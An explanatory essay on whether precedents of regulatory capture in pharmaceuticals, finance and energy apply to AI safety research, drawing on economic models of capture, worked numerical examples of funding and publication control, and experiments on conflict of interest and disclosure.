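# Where pharmaceutical, finance and energy precedents break down for AI safety research

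## Capture in drugs, finance and energy, and four ways AI differs

Capture occurs when experts or officials whose job is to check an industry come to serve its interests, whether or not they are dishonest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to describe government regulators, and George Stigler of the University of Chicago published the best-known version in 1971. Others have since extended it to the doctors, economists and scientists whose judgement regulators rely on. Many of the familiar cases come from drugs, banking and energy.

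In the 2020s critics began to cite such cases as warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), and particularly about AI safety research, which studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) compares AI research to a hypothetical in which tobacco companies pay for most of the world's largest health policy conference. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. But when Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, most did not think US policy yet reflected capture, though many worried about the industry's influence.

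The drug, finance and energy cases are a guide to AI only to the extent that the industries are alike, and AI is said to differ in four ways. First, knowledge about AI originates in companies. Second, outsiders cannot reproduce the companies' models or computing power. Third, many AI researchers took up the work to reduce risk. Fourth, companies do not need a regulator's license to sell a model.

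### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a stricter definition than the one above. They count regulation as captured only when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that critics could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Hardly any case meets all three requirements. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new agency, from weak capture, where the regulator still does some good. They suspect that weak capture is common.

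The broader definition drops the requirement of intent, because some forms of influence work without anyone meaning to distort anything. This makes capture easier to allege, so it is important to specify the channel of influence.

Capture works through six main channels. The most obvious is money. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded partly by fees from the banks it supervised, and according to Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, it seems to have courted them by promising lax rules. A second channel is the selection of people, which requires no bribery. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how drug companies in the early 1980s funded honest heart specialists whose methods already suited the companies. A third is control over what outsiders may see. Angell and Relman, two physicians known for criticizing the drug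 industry's ties to medicine, describe sponsors who did not let investigators see all the data from their own trials. In 2001 the editors of thirteen medical journals responded by refusing reports on new drugs unless the authors vouched that they had full access to the data.

Publication control is a company's power to delay, redact or block what others publish from its data. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) found 456 trial plans from 2000 to 2003 that mentioned a publication agreement with a company. Of these, 393 gave the company the right to disapprove or at least review papers. Job moves, known as the "revolving door", are the most familiar channel of capture. US financial regulators missed frauds and toxic loans while their staff moved between Washington and Wall Street.

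Shared outlook, the last of the six channels, is agreement that comes from common training, friends and status. Zingales (2014), in *Preventing Economists' Capture*, gives the example of France, where an unusually large part of the governing elite trained as engineers at the École Polytechnique and nuclear power supplies a larger share of energy than in any other country. France also has very little oil or gas of its own, so the example is more an illustration than proof. Kwak divides this channel into three parts, listed by ProMarket: regulators lean toward the views of people they count as their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people they know.

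### The three precedents

Doctors at university hospitals had most of the medical expertise and ran most US clinical trials in the 1980s. Companies offered them research contracts, which brought publications and standing. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown had proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, while warning that the available drugs could make matters worse. Lown's group tested drugs by counting deaths, which takes years, but the companies paid other cardiologists who counted irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks. When one of these cardiologists found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled the contracts. The quick method became standard, and its advocates wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was responsible for checking the drugs. In 1989 a large randomized trial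 showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate of at least tens of thousands of deaths. *United States Private-Sector Physicians and Pharmaceutical Contract Research* (Fisher and Kalbaugh, 2012) reports estimates from 2005 that doctors outside universities had by then come to run more than 70 percent of US trials.

The case for capture is less clear in finance. Banks knew their own products best, and the economists who studied banks wanted their data, consulting work and sometimes jobs. Over the two decades before the crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators (chiefly the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) repeatedly loosened the rules. Large investment banks, for instance, won permission to calculate their capital with their own internal models.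 When the Comptroller proposed in 2003 to override more state banking law, the agency received more than 2,700 letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept the core of it. Some outside economists also played down the risk. In Chicago Booth's *Preventing Economists’ Capture*, a shorter version of the argument, Zingales recalls studies that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac commissioned from well-known economists, one of which put the chance of a severe shock below one in 500,000. Yet Kwak hesitates to call all this capture, because reasonable people could believe at the time that deregulation served the public, and asks why the agencies' honest mistakes so often favored the industry.

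Energy offers two different cases, one without a regulator and one with. In the late 1970s, Exxon's own scientists produced strong evidence of climate change and accurate forecasts of warming. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the company chose not to disclose this evidence, and that decades of delay followed. Fossil fuel companies later sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, which drew attention from the product to its users. No agency licensed fuels for their effect on the climate, so independent science was the only check. Offshore drilling did have a regulator, the Minerals Management Service, but its inspectors fraternized with the managers of the companies they inspected. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, commentators called the agency a rubber stamp for BP. Carpenter and Moss find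 that claim plausible but insist that it is far from proven.

### Who does AI safety research

Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for signs of deception, study models' internal workings, and devise training methods that keep a model's behavior in line with what people intend (alignment). Much of this work happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers there can study a model before its release, and they can also study its training records and how customers use it. Working inside these companies also influences what researchers study. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), corporate work leans toward alignment and testing before release, and gives less attention to problems such as bias in models already in use.

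University researchers have more freedom than industry researchers but fewer resources. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of safety and ethics experts, several participants doubted the neutrality of industry research, and one preferred universities for their ethical oversight. Another said there is also prejudice against academia, since safety researchers tend to think that much of the good work has come from outside traditional academia.

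Outside evaluators form a third group, alongside the companies and the universities. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how long and how difficult a task an AI system can carry out by itself. Apollo Research, in London, looks for models that deceive their developers or users. Britain and the United States also have government testers, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All of these evaluators need help from the developers, above all model access, which can range from sending a model questions to inspecting its internal parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI also own shares in the companies, and recommends that the lead auditor of a company hold none of its stock directly. A researcher is fully independent if their pay, data and right to publish do not depend on the developer they are studying. By that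 standard, many people in the field are only partly independent.

### Why the four differences could cut either way

AI knowledge comes from companies more now than it did in the past. The foundations of generative AI first appeared in universities, but industry later took over and produced 90 percent of notable models in 2024. A regulator with no outside body of knowledge has to ask the industry. Zingales describes how agencies in that position trade favorable treatment for information, and gives the example of the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The administration needed facts quickly, established investment banks supplied them, and the banks gained some influence over the legislation. Industry's dominance of AI research might still weaken capture in one way, because readers can discount a study that carries the developer's name, whereas drug companies needed independent doctors whose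 names carried weight. AI also differs less from other industries than this may suggest, since they too had knowledge of their own products: drug companies develop and test their own drugs, asbestos companies were among the first to notice the damage to workers' lungs, and Exxon had its own climate forecasts.

The gap in models and computing power seems to favor the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who write mostly about social media, argue that technology differs from most other fields because the industry that regulation would govern also generates and controls the data. When Meta let academics study its platforms during the 2020 US election, it had to approve every experimental design, and the project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Finance offers an example of open data working against capture. Zingales points out that the efficient-markets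 hypothesis, which was unwelcome to people who sell stock-picking, emerged just as the University of Chicago opened a database of share prices to all researchers. In AI, inexpensive testing by people whom no company pays might also weaken capture. Counting deaths among heart patients took years and a great deal of money, whereas anyone with an account can put thousands of questions to a released AI model in a day. Anyone with suitable hardware can also take apart an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download.

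A safety researcher who joined an AI developer to reduce the risks of AI has a reason to object, or to resign publicly, that an ordinary employee lacks. Even *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), an essay that argues for the comparison with tobacco, concedes that leading figures in AI draw attention to the dangers of their own technology, though it also offers the cynical reading that talk of danger lets the companies pose as the only people who can manage it. But sincerity may not protect researchers from capture. The cardiologists whom drug companies funded held their views before they received the money, and Zingales observes that most economists and regulators chose their careers for noble reasons. A company may even gain more from a sincere safety team than from a cynical one, because outsiders are more likely to believe it.

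AI has no licensing regulator, meaning a public body whose approval the law requires before a sale, although by late 2026 the United States had an informal review of new models that some people call licensing in all but name. A quick measure of a heart drug's success was worth money to the manufacturer because the FDA might accept it as grounds for approval. Where the law requires no approval, a company has less reason to skew the evidence to get it. But it may have more reason to skew the evidence to keep approval from becoming mandatory, and no agency can compel it to hand over its data. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. This is the reverse of Stigler's classic pattern, in which established companies welcome heavy regulation because it shuts out rivals.

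### When a precedent carries over

A precedent can reasonably be applied to AI only where the conditions its mechanism needs also hold there. Holman and Bruner state such conditions for the heart drugs: researchers began with diverse methods, the profession rewarded productivity, and companies could choose whom to fund. Zingales does the same for job moves, which influence a regulator only if the outside job pays significantly better. Advocacy groups pay modestly, so they cannot influence regulators this way.

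Drug companies pay doctors to speak to other doctors about a disease and the drug that treats it. The practice makes commercial sense because patients do not choose their own prescription drugs. A very large number of doctors choose for them, one prescription at a time, and those doctors listen to colleagues. The mechanism therefore depends on a large profession outside the company whose members' individual choices sell the product. AI safety researchers do not meet those conditions. Their field is small, and businesses, programmers and ordinary users decide which model to buy without needing a safety researcher's approval. Programmers who recommend a coding tool to their employer are closer to the doctor's position, but nobody relies on them to judge whether the model is safe. The speaking-fee precedent therefore gives no ground for predicting that developers will pay safety researchers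 to raise sales, though other reasons to expect capture remain. A developer might still pay a prominent expert because legislators listen to that expert, but that would be a different mechanism, dependent on a few influential people and an audience in government, and it would require separate evidence.

No single kind of evidence will settle whether the conditions hold. A theoretical model can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates in real laboratories. Holman and Bruner, for example, simulated scientists whose beliefs funding could not change, and industry money still moved the group toward the worse treatment. Experiments can establish that a payment changes a judgement, but usually a small one over a short time, which is quite different from influence over a career. Comparisons of company-funded with independent studies can reveal a funding effect, a difference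 in what the two groups find on the same question, but the difference looks much the same whether the money influenced the researchers or companies selected which researchers to fund. Counts of who employs whom measure dependence, but not what researchers conclude.

Documents have their own limits. The trial plans that Kasenda and colleagues read record a company's right to review or disapprove a paper, but not how often a company used it. The plans do give some reason to doubt published assurances, because 18 of 25 articles in which the authors suggested they had been free to publish came from trials whose plans contained restrictions. Records of access to AI models similarly establish only what an outsider could have examined. Surveys and case reports can reveal motives and events that companies keep private, but their samples are unrepresentative. Wei and colleagues picked their 17 experts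 partly for convenience and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

Laws and official papers show what powers an agency has, which people readily mistake for what it does. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older it got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected.

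## What models of capture assume and predict

In the early economic models of capture, an industry pays politicians for rules it likes or pays an official to keep quiet. Later writers on banking and medicine explained how an industry could get much the same result without bribing anyone. Each model applies only under certain conditions, and AI meets some of them better than others.

### Buying the rules

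Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treated regulation as something an industry can acquire. An industry can profit from the state's powers to tax, forbid and compel. Stigler named four things it might want: cash subsidies, barriers against new rivals, action against substitute products (butter producers would want margarine suppressed) and legally enforced price-fixing. Industries seldom choose cash, because new entrants would share it. US oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive if the industry could have kept it all.

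The industry gives political parties votes and resources, such as campaign money, in exchange for favors. Voters put up with this because any one favor harms each of them too little to justify the effort of learning about it. But a legislator who refuses ten large industries makes determined enemies of them all.

Stigler's own evidence was uneven. In the early 1930s, US states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. The theory roughly predicts this pattern, but it did less well at explaining when states began to license eleven occupations, from barbers to lawyers. More than half of the statistical relationships were not significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary article in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among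 the paper's weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's paper never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

A milder version of the theory may be more useful. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's restatement, in which rules can make people safer and still protect large companies, because large companies can better afford to comply. His examples are the FDA's requirement for proof that new drugs are safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the business.

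No regulator licenses AI developers, so none can grant them control over entry, the favor Stigler thought every politically powerful industry would seek. His theory still predicts that established developers will come to want a license if its costs fall mainly on smaller rivals, though perhaps not very badly, since the price of computing power already keeps most rivals out. Open-weight models are the most likely target, because they are substitutes for closed models, roughly as margarine is for butter. The researchers' commitment to reducing risk hardly matters in this theory, because the industry pays politicians and can ignore the researchers. It matters only because Stigler expected voters to be harder to ignore when they can get information more easily. Researchers can help inform voters by publishing warnings, but not when their knowledge stays inside companies.

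### The price of silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) centers on an expert whose job is to find things out, a role missing from Stigler's theory. In the model, an agency investigates a monopoly firm, and Congress sets the terms on which the firm operates. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress sees only the final cost and cannot tell whether a low cost comes from cheap technology or hard work. The agency sometimes discovers which technology the firm has and sometimes learns nothing. It can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

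A firm with cheap technology gains by passing for one with expensive technology. Suppose that Congress asks an expensive firm to cut its costs by 6 units, and that the effort costs the firm, in millions of dollars, half the square of the cut. Congress then has to pay the firm $18 million for its trouble. A cheap firm that starts 2 units lower can reach the same final cost with a cut of only 4, which costs it $8 million, and it keeps the other $10 million. Economists call this an information rent: profit that the firm earns only because Congress does not know the truth. In general the rent is

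Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ),

where e is the cut that Congress asks of the expensive firm, ψ(e) is what the effort costs, and Δβ is the cheap firm's head start.

If the agency reports that the technology is cheap, the firm loses the whole rent. The firm will therefore pay up to $10 million for a report that the agency found nothing. The officials will not get the full benefit of that money, because bribes carry legal risks and favors such as entertainment are worth less to them than cash. Laffont and Tirole assume that each dollar of benefit to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, so a higher λ means that influence is more expensive. Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it more for an unwelcome report than for an empty one. If s₁ is the agency's income when it reports cheap technology and s₀ its income when it reports nothing, the condition is

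s₁ − s₀ ≥ Φ(e) / (1 + λ).

With a rent of $10 million, the bonus for honesty has to be at least $8 million if λ is 0.25 and at least $5 million if λ is 1. Congress pays no more than it must, so under the best policy the bonus equals the minimum.

Congress can also reduce the rent. If it asks the expensive firm for a cut of 4 units instead of 6, the rent falls from $10 million to $6 million, and the bonus at a λ of 0.25 falls from $8 million to $4.8 million. The public bears the cost of the firm being less efficient. Nobody in this part of the model takes a bribe, because Congress has made sure that no bribe is worth paying. Laffont and Tirole conclude that visible collusion is probably a small part of the problem, and that most of the cost of capture comes from the clumsy rules that prevent it. The absence of known collusion therefore does not prove that the threat of capture has no cost.

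In this model, the researchers' commitment to reducing risk makes their silence more expensive to buy, but the bonus they would need to resist still grows with the firm's stake. Laffont and Tirole note that an official's concern for public service raises λ, because favors are worth less to someone who feels bad about accepting them. A very committed evaluator with a λ of 4 would need a bonus of only $2 million to resist a firm with a rent of $10 million. If the rent were $1 billion, the same evaluator would need $200 million.

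People with public-spirited aims do not always want disclosure either. In one version of the model, environmentalists want the firm to produce less because production pollutes. A poorly informed Congress orders less output, so both the environmentalists and the firm gain from its ignorance. The better organized the environmentalists are, the larger the firm's rent, as long as Congress cannot do without the firm. Safety researchers could likewise side with the developer on secrecy if they fear that publishing a dangerous capability would help criminals.

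*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that a firm may prefer to reward a lenient regulator with a lucrative future job rather than a bribe. A bribe has to stay hidden, but current regulators can see a former regulator in a good job at the firm and learn that it rewards leniency. The paper also finds that allowing such moves only after certain reports usually works better than banning them completely.

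The model requires a firm that knows more than its overseers, a checker who can discover and prove the truth, an overseer who can reward the checker, and some way for the firm to offer the checker more. AI companies' lead in knowledge strengthens the first condition, since it increases the information rent. Because outsiders lack models and computing power, no one else can expose a report that an evaluator suppresses, but an evaluator with poor model access will also learn little worth suppressing. The lack of a licensing regulator is a bigger problem for the model, because there may be nobody to pay the checker's bonus. It also removes an option that Laffont and Tirole give to Congress, which can end the rent by refusing to let an expensive firm operate. A developer can punish an honest evaluator by ending its access, which in the model's terms lowers s₁. The bonus for honesty would then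 have to cover that loss as well.

### Agreement without payment

Regulators can be captured without payment, through a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. Bank regulators accepted doubtful theories partly because they could not check them. The old rule treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, and everyone knew it was crude. Regulators who did not follow the mathematics of the new risk models had to choose between that rule and a theory backed by famous economists, and in such cases people fall back on trust.

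Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a bank by the team setting up a new federal bureau to protect bank customers. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who turned out to work for the bank's regulator. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a regulator's staff can come to feel part of the bank they oversee.

Kwak lists five things that make this kind of capture more likely: regulators and industry people resemble each other, the industry has a social purpose that regulators can believe in, it has high status, the two sides have many social ties, and the questions are so technical that it is hard to tell who gains from the answers. AI safety appears to fit all five. Companies are the natural ones to ask because of what they know, and outsiders who cannot repeat a company's tests have to rely on its reputation.

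A commitment to reducing risk could make safety researchers either more or less susceptible to capture. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who probably joined with strong views about protecting the environment and expect each other to act on them. Safety researchers may resist developers for the same reason. But a developer with a large safety team employs people who share their purpose, which gives researchers common ground with the developer. The lack of a licensing regulator makes less difference, because evaluators and legislators' advisers can come to share developers' outlook long before an agency exists.

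The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any case in which a regulator agrees with an industry. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, says that the hard part was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology, and he concedes that in most cases no one can prove that culture decided the outcome. He does point out that a regulator who sells favors will take a better offer from the other side, whereas one who has adopted an industry's outlook will not, and may not respond to argument either. In 2005, the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. The policy stayed the same, and the senior figures who criticized him may have been captured or may just have disagreed with him.

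### Bias without a biased researcher

Kwak describes regulators who come to hold an opinion they might not otherwise have held, but Holman and Bruner's industrial selection does not require anyone to change their opinion.

Suppose 100 honest researchers study a real hazard. Fifty use a method that detects it in 20 percent of studies, and fifty use one that detects it in 80 percent. If everyone does one study, the first group reports the hazard 10 times and the second group 40 times, so 50 percent of studies report it. Now suppose a company funds only the users of the weaker method, and each of them produces three studies. They report the hazard 30 times in 150 studies. The other group still reports it 40 times in 50 studies, so the overall share falls to 70 in 200, or 35 percent.

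New researchers tend to learn from whoever publishes most. The weaker method now accounts for 150 of 200 studies, so 75 of the next 100 researchers adopt it and 25 adopt the better one. If the company keeps funding the weaker method, its users publish 225 studies, 45 of which report the hazard, and the others publish 25 studies, 20 of which report it. The share of studies reporting the hazard falls to 65 in 250, or 26 percent, without anyone lying or changing a result. If the company then withdrew its money and everyone went back to one study each, the share would recover only to 35 percent, because three quarters of researchers would still be using the weaker method.

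Holman and Bruner's simulation is more realistic. Twenty scientists choose between two treatments that succeed 50 and 45 percent of the time. In each round, every scientist tries the treatment they currently believe is better, then revises that belief based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. The scientists' methods differ, so the same treatment may look better in one laboratory than in another. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method is biased toward the worse treatment by more than a set margin. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and the replacement learns a method from one of the others. The chance of learning from a particular scientist equals that scientist's share of all the trials.

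Even modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment, and more money made it less likely still. When all the scientists used the same method, the funding had no effect, because the company had no basis for choosing among them. The more the methods varied, the less often the group found the better treatment, even without a company.

Public money could even make things worse, because a public funder that rewarded the most productive scientists rewarded many whom the company had made productive. Public funding helped only when the funder ignored the trials that the company had paid for. This is plausible, since many of the company-funded researchers in the heart-drug case also had grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) consider a more drastic remedy, handing out research money at random so that past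 output gives no advantage.

This model of capture applies under the same conditions as in the heart-drug case: varied methods, rewards for output and a company free to choose whom to fund. AI safety research probably has the variety, because it is young and has few settled methods. A developer also has more to offer or withhold than a drug company had, because it controls model access and computing power as well as money. However, testing released AI models is cheap, so researchers can still publish a great deal without a company's support, which limits its influence. Developers also have one less reason to seek flattering tests, because they need no regulator's approval, though the tests that researchers settle on now may later be written into law. In the model, capture can occur even when every scientist wants only the truth, so a commitment to reducing risk gives no protection.

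### When the company hires the careful researchers

The heart-drug companies left the cautious researchers alone, but an AI developer may recruit them. Suppose the company in the example hires the 50 researchers with the better method. They do one study each, and find the hazard 40 times and miss it 10 times. The company publishes all 10 null results (studies that found nothing) but only 20 of the 40 detections. The 50 researchers outside use the weaker method and publish everything, which adds 10 detections and 40 null results. Only 30 of the 80 published studies (37.5 percent) report the hazard, even though the company hired the most careful researchers in the field.

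Other choices by the company lead to quite different records:

| Whom the company hires | What it publishes | Published studies | Studies reporting the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 better detectors | Everything | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| The 50 better detectors | All null results, half of the detections | 80 | 30 (37.5%) |
| The 50 weaker detectors | All null results, half of the detections | 95 | 45 (47.4%) |
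| The 50 better detectors, who do three studies each | Everything | 200 | 130 (65%) |

Hiring good researchers does no harm by itself. If the company gives them the means to do more research and publishes what they find, the public learns more than it would have without the company. The harm comes from publication control, and it is greater when the company has hired the researchers who are better at detecting hazards, because it can then suppress their findings. Even so, 20 of the company's 30 published studies (67 percent) report the hazard, compared with 20 percent of the outsiders' studies. Anyone who compared the two to look for a funding effect would conclude that the company was the more honest source.

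For this to work, the company must attract the best detectors and be able to withhold their results, and outsiders must be unable to repeat the missing studies. All of this is easier because companies know more than outsiders, who also lack models and computing power. The lack of a licensing regulator helps the company too, since an agency that could demand every result before a sale would find the 20 missing detections. Commitment may draw careful people to the company, but it might also lead them to protest. If they got half of the withheld detections released, the share would rise from 37.5 to 44.4 percent.

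*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models a related tactic, selective sharing, in which a propagandist shares only the real results that suit its case. The tactic works best when the question is hard, many scientists are working on it and each collects little data, because small studies often go wrong by chance and the propagandist can pick out the ones that did. AI research has some protection because outsiders can test released models cheaply and collect large samples, which are less likely to mislead by chance. But large samples do not help researchers whose method overlooks the hazard, and tests of released models do not cover models that only the developer can use.

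Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue that technology companies already combine selection with publication control. Staff scientists are generally under nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper by Facebook employees that reported a large fall in hate speech after the company acted against it. They know of no published research by the company on measures that failed, but they think it more likely than not that some did. That guess is reasonable, but it is based on the absence of published research, and leaked documents are among the few things that could confirm it.

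The paper also describes design bias, a subtler problem that can arise even when no results are withheld. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten. Joint studies with academics on possible harms during the 2020 election used a stricter test, which corrected for the number of questions asked. One of them found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 percent among people who left the platform. The result had a p-value of 0.015 (the probability of so strong a result by chance), which would have passed the usual test, but correction raised it to 0.076 and the study did not count it as significant. Strict correction is good practice when researchers test many outcomes at once, so the contrast doesn't prove bad faith, but it does mean that the benefits and harms were judged by different tests.

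Publishing a research plan in advance is the usual defense against such choices. Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a company can look at its own data privately before deciding which study to announce. They suggest that journals require approval by an independent ethics board, and perhaps registration, for all research on people, including company research. This would at least give some idea of how much goes unpublished. But much AI safety testing involves no human subjects, so the rule would not cover it.

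### Do the models assume their result?

A skeptic could fairly say that these models build their conclusions into their assumptions. The company in the constructed example succeeds because one method was set to find the hazard four times as often as the other. If both methods found it in half of all studies, the share of studies finding it would stay at 50 percent no matter whom the company funded. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency can hide evidence, and then show that a firm will pay to have evidence hidden. They also assume a Congress that wants only the general good, which they admit is an oversimplification.

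The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* offers the good reply that an idealized model can serve as a counterexample. Many people believe that industry money distorts science by corrupting scientists, and policies such as conflict-of-interest statements and ethics training rest on that belief. In the industrial selection model, money distorts science without corrupting anyone, which is enough to refute the claim that corruption is the only route. The model is a reason not to rely on conflict-of-interest statements alone, though it gives no reason to abandon them.

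The models also produce results that are not obvious from their assumptions. In these models, rewarding productive scientists with public money could help the company, and well-organized environmentalists could raise a polluter's profits. Researchers can use such results to decide what to look for, such as whether a public grant committee counts papers that a developer paid for.

The models cannot show which kind of capture is at work in a particular field. If a company funds the weaker researchers, 35 percent of published studies report the hazard. If it hires the better researchers and withholds half of their detections, 37.5 percent do. Someone who sees only the published studies could hardly tell the two fields apart, although the first needs funding for the neglected method and the second needs the withheld results released.

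## Experiments on payment and honest judgement

In Laffont and Tirole's model, a checker with a sense of public duty requires a larger bribe to stay silent. People who expect committed AI safety researchers to resist capture rely on much the same idea. It fails if those researchers favor their employer without noticing, because they would not know there was a bias to resist. Experimenters can test for this bias by changing who a person works for, or who pays them, and keeping everything else the same.

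### Judging for a client

Accounting rules leave many cases open, and auditors then have to use their judgement. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five hypothetical cases of this kind to 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Half of the auditors read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, and those working for the investor 21 percent (p = 0.037).

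The difference is small, but there was no real client and nobody had to defend an answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

In a second experiment, 112 people role-played negotiating the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents wrote valuations that only the experimenters would see. An agent earned an extra $3 for a valuation within $3 million of $14 million, the value eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company, so agents had no financial reason to favour their clients in these valuations. Yet after reading the same documents, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and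 the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. A third experiment, with another 112 people, produced a similar gap between the two sides. There, 57 percent of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent were.

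The form of payment seemed to matter less than the role. In the second experiment, some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them afterwards. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private valuations. But the experiment had only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money. The sums were also tiny compared with a salary or shares in an AI company.

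Lawsuits show a similar bias. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments in which people took the part of plaintiff or defendant, read the same case file and predicted what a judge had awarded. Each side weighed the evidence in its own favor, which kept some of them from reaching a settlement. Babcock and Loewenstein also found the bias among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They report that correcting the bias can reduce impasses.

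Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction" in professionals, who often don't realize how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An in-house researcher deciding whether an odd test result is a warning sign or a glitch is in much the same position as an auditor. A commitment to reducing risk would help that researcher refuse a bribe, but it would help less against a bias that people underestimate even when they are paid to be accurate.

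But commitment might also change whose side the researcher takes. The people in these experiments favored whoever they were working for. A safety researcher who feels answerable to the public, or to colleagues who worry about the same dangers, might lean toward seeing danger in an ambiguous result. We can't tell from the experiments which loyalty would be stronger inside a company.

### Warning the audience

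The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that readers can make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this on 147 students with jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely and gave the estimators a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group where advisers gained from high guesses, their incentive was disclosed to the estimator in large bold type under the suggestion.

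| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

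Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers raised their suggestions by another $4, while the gap between suggestion and estimate grew by only about $2.50. The estimators' errors increased significantly, and the fall in their pay was just short of significance (p = 0.052). Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect, and may also feel that a fair warning gives them moral license to mislead.

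In the coin experiment, people tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. It involved 261 people and used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average. Those who gained from high guesses by the estimators suggested $236,137 when nobody disclosed this and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but disclosure had a similar effect on earnings.

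People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain mentions a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggestion that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some first read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted to push their answer up or down, but these warnings made no significant difference.

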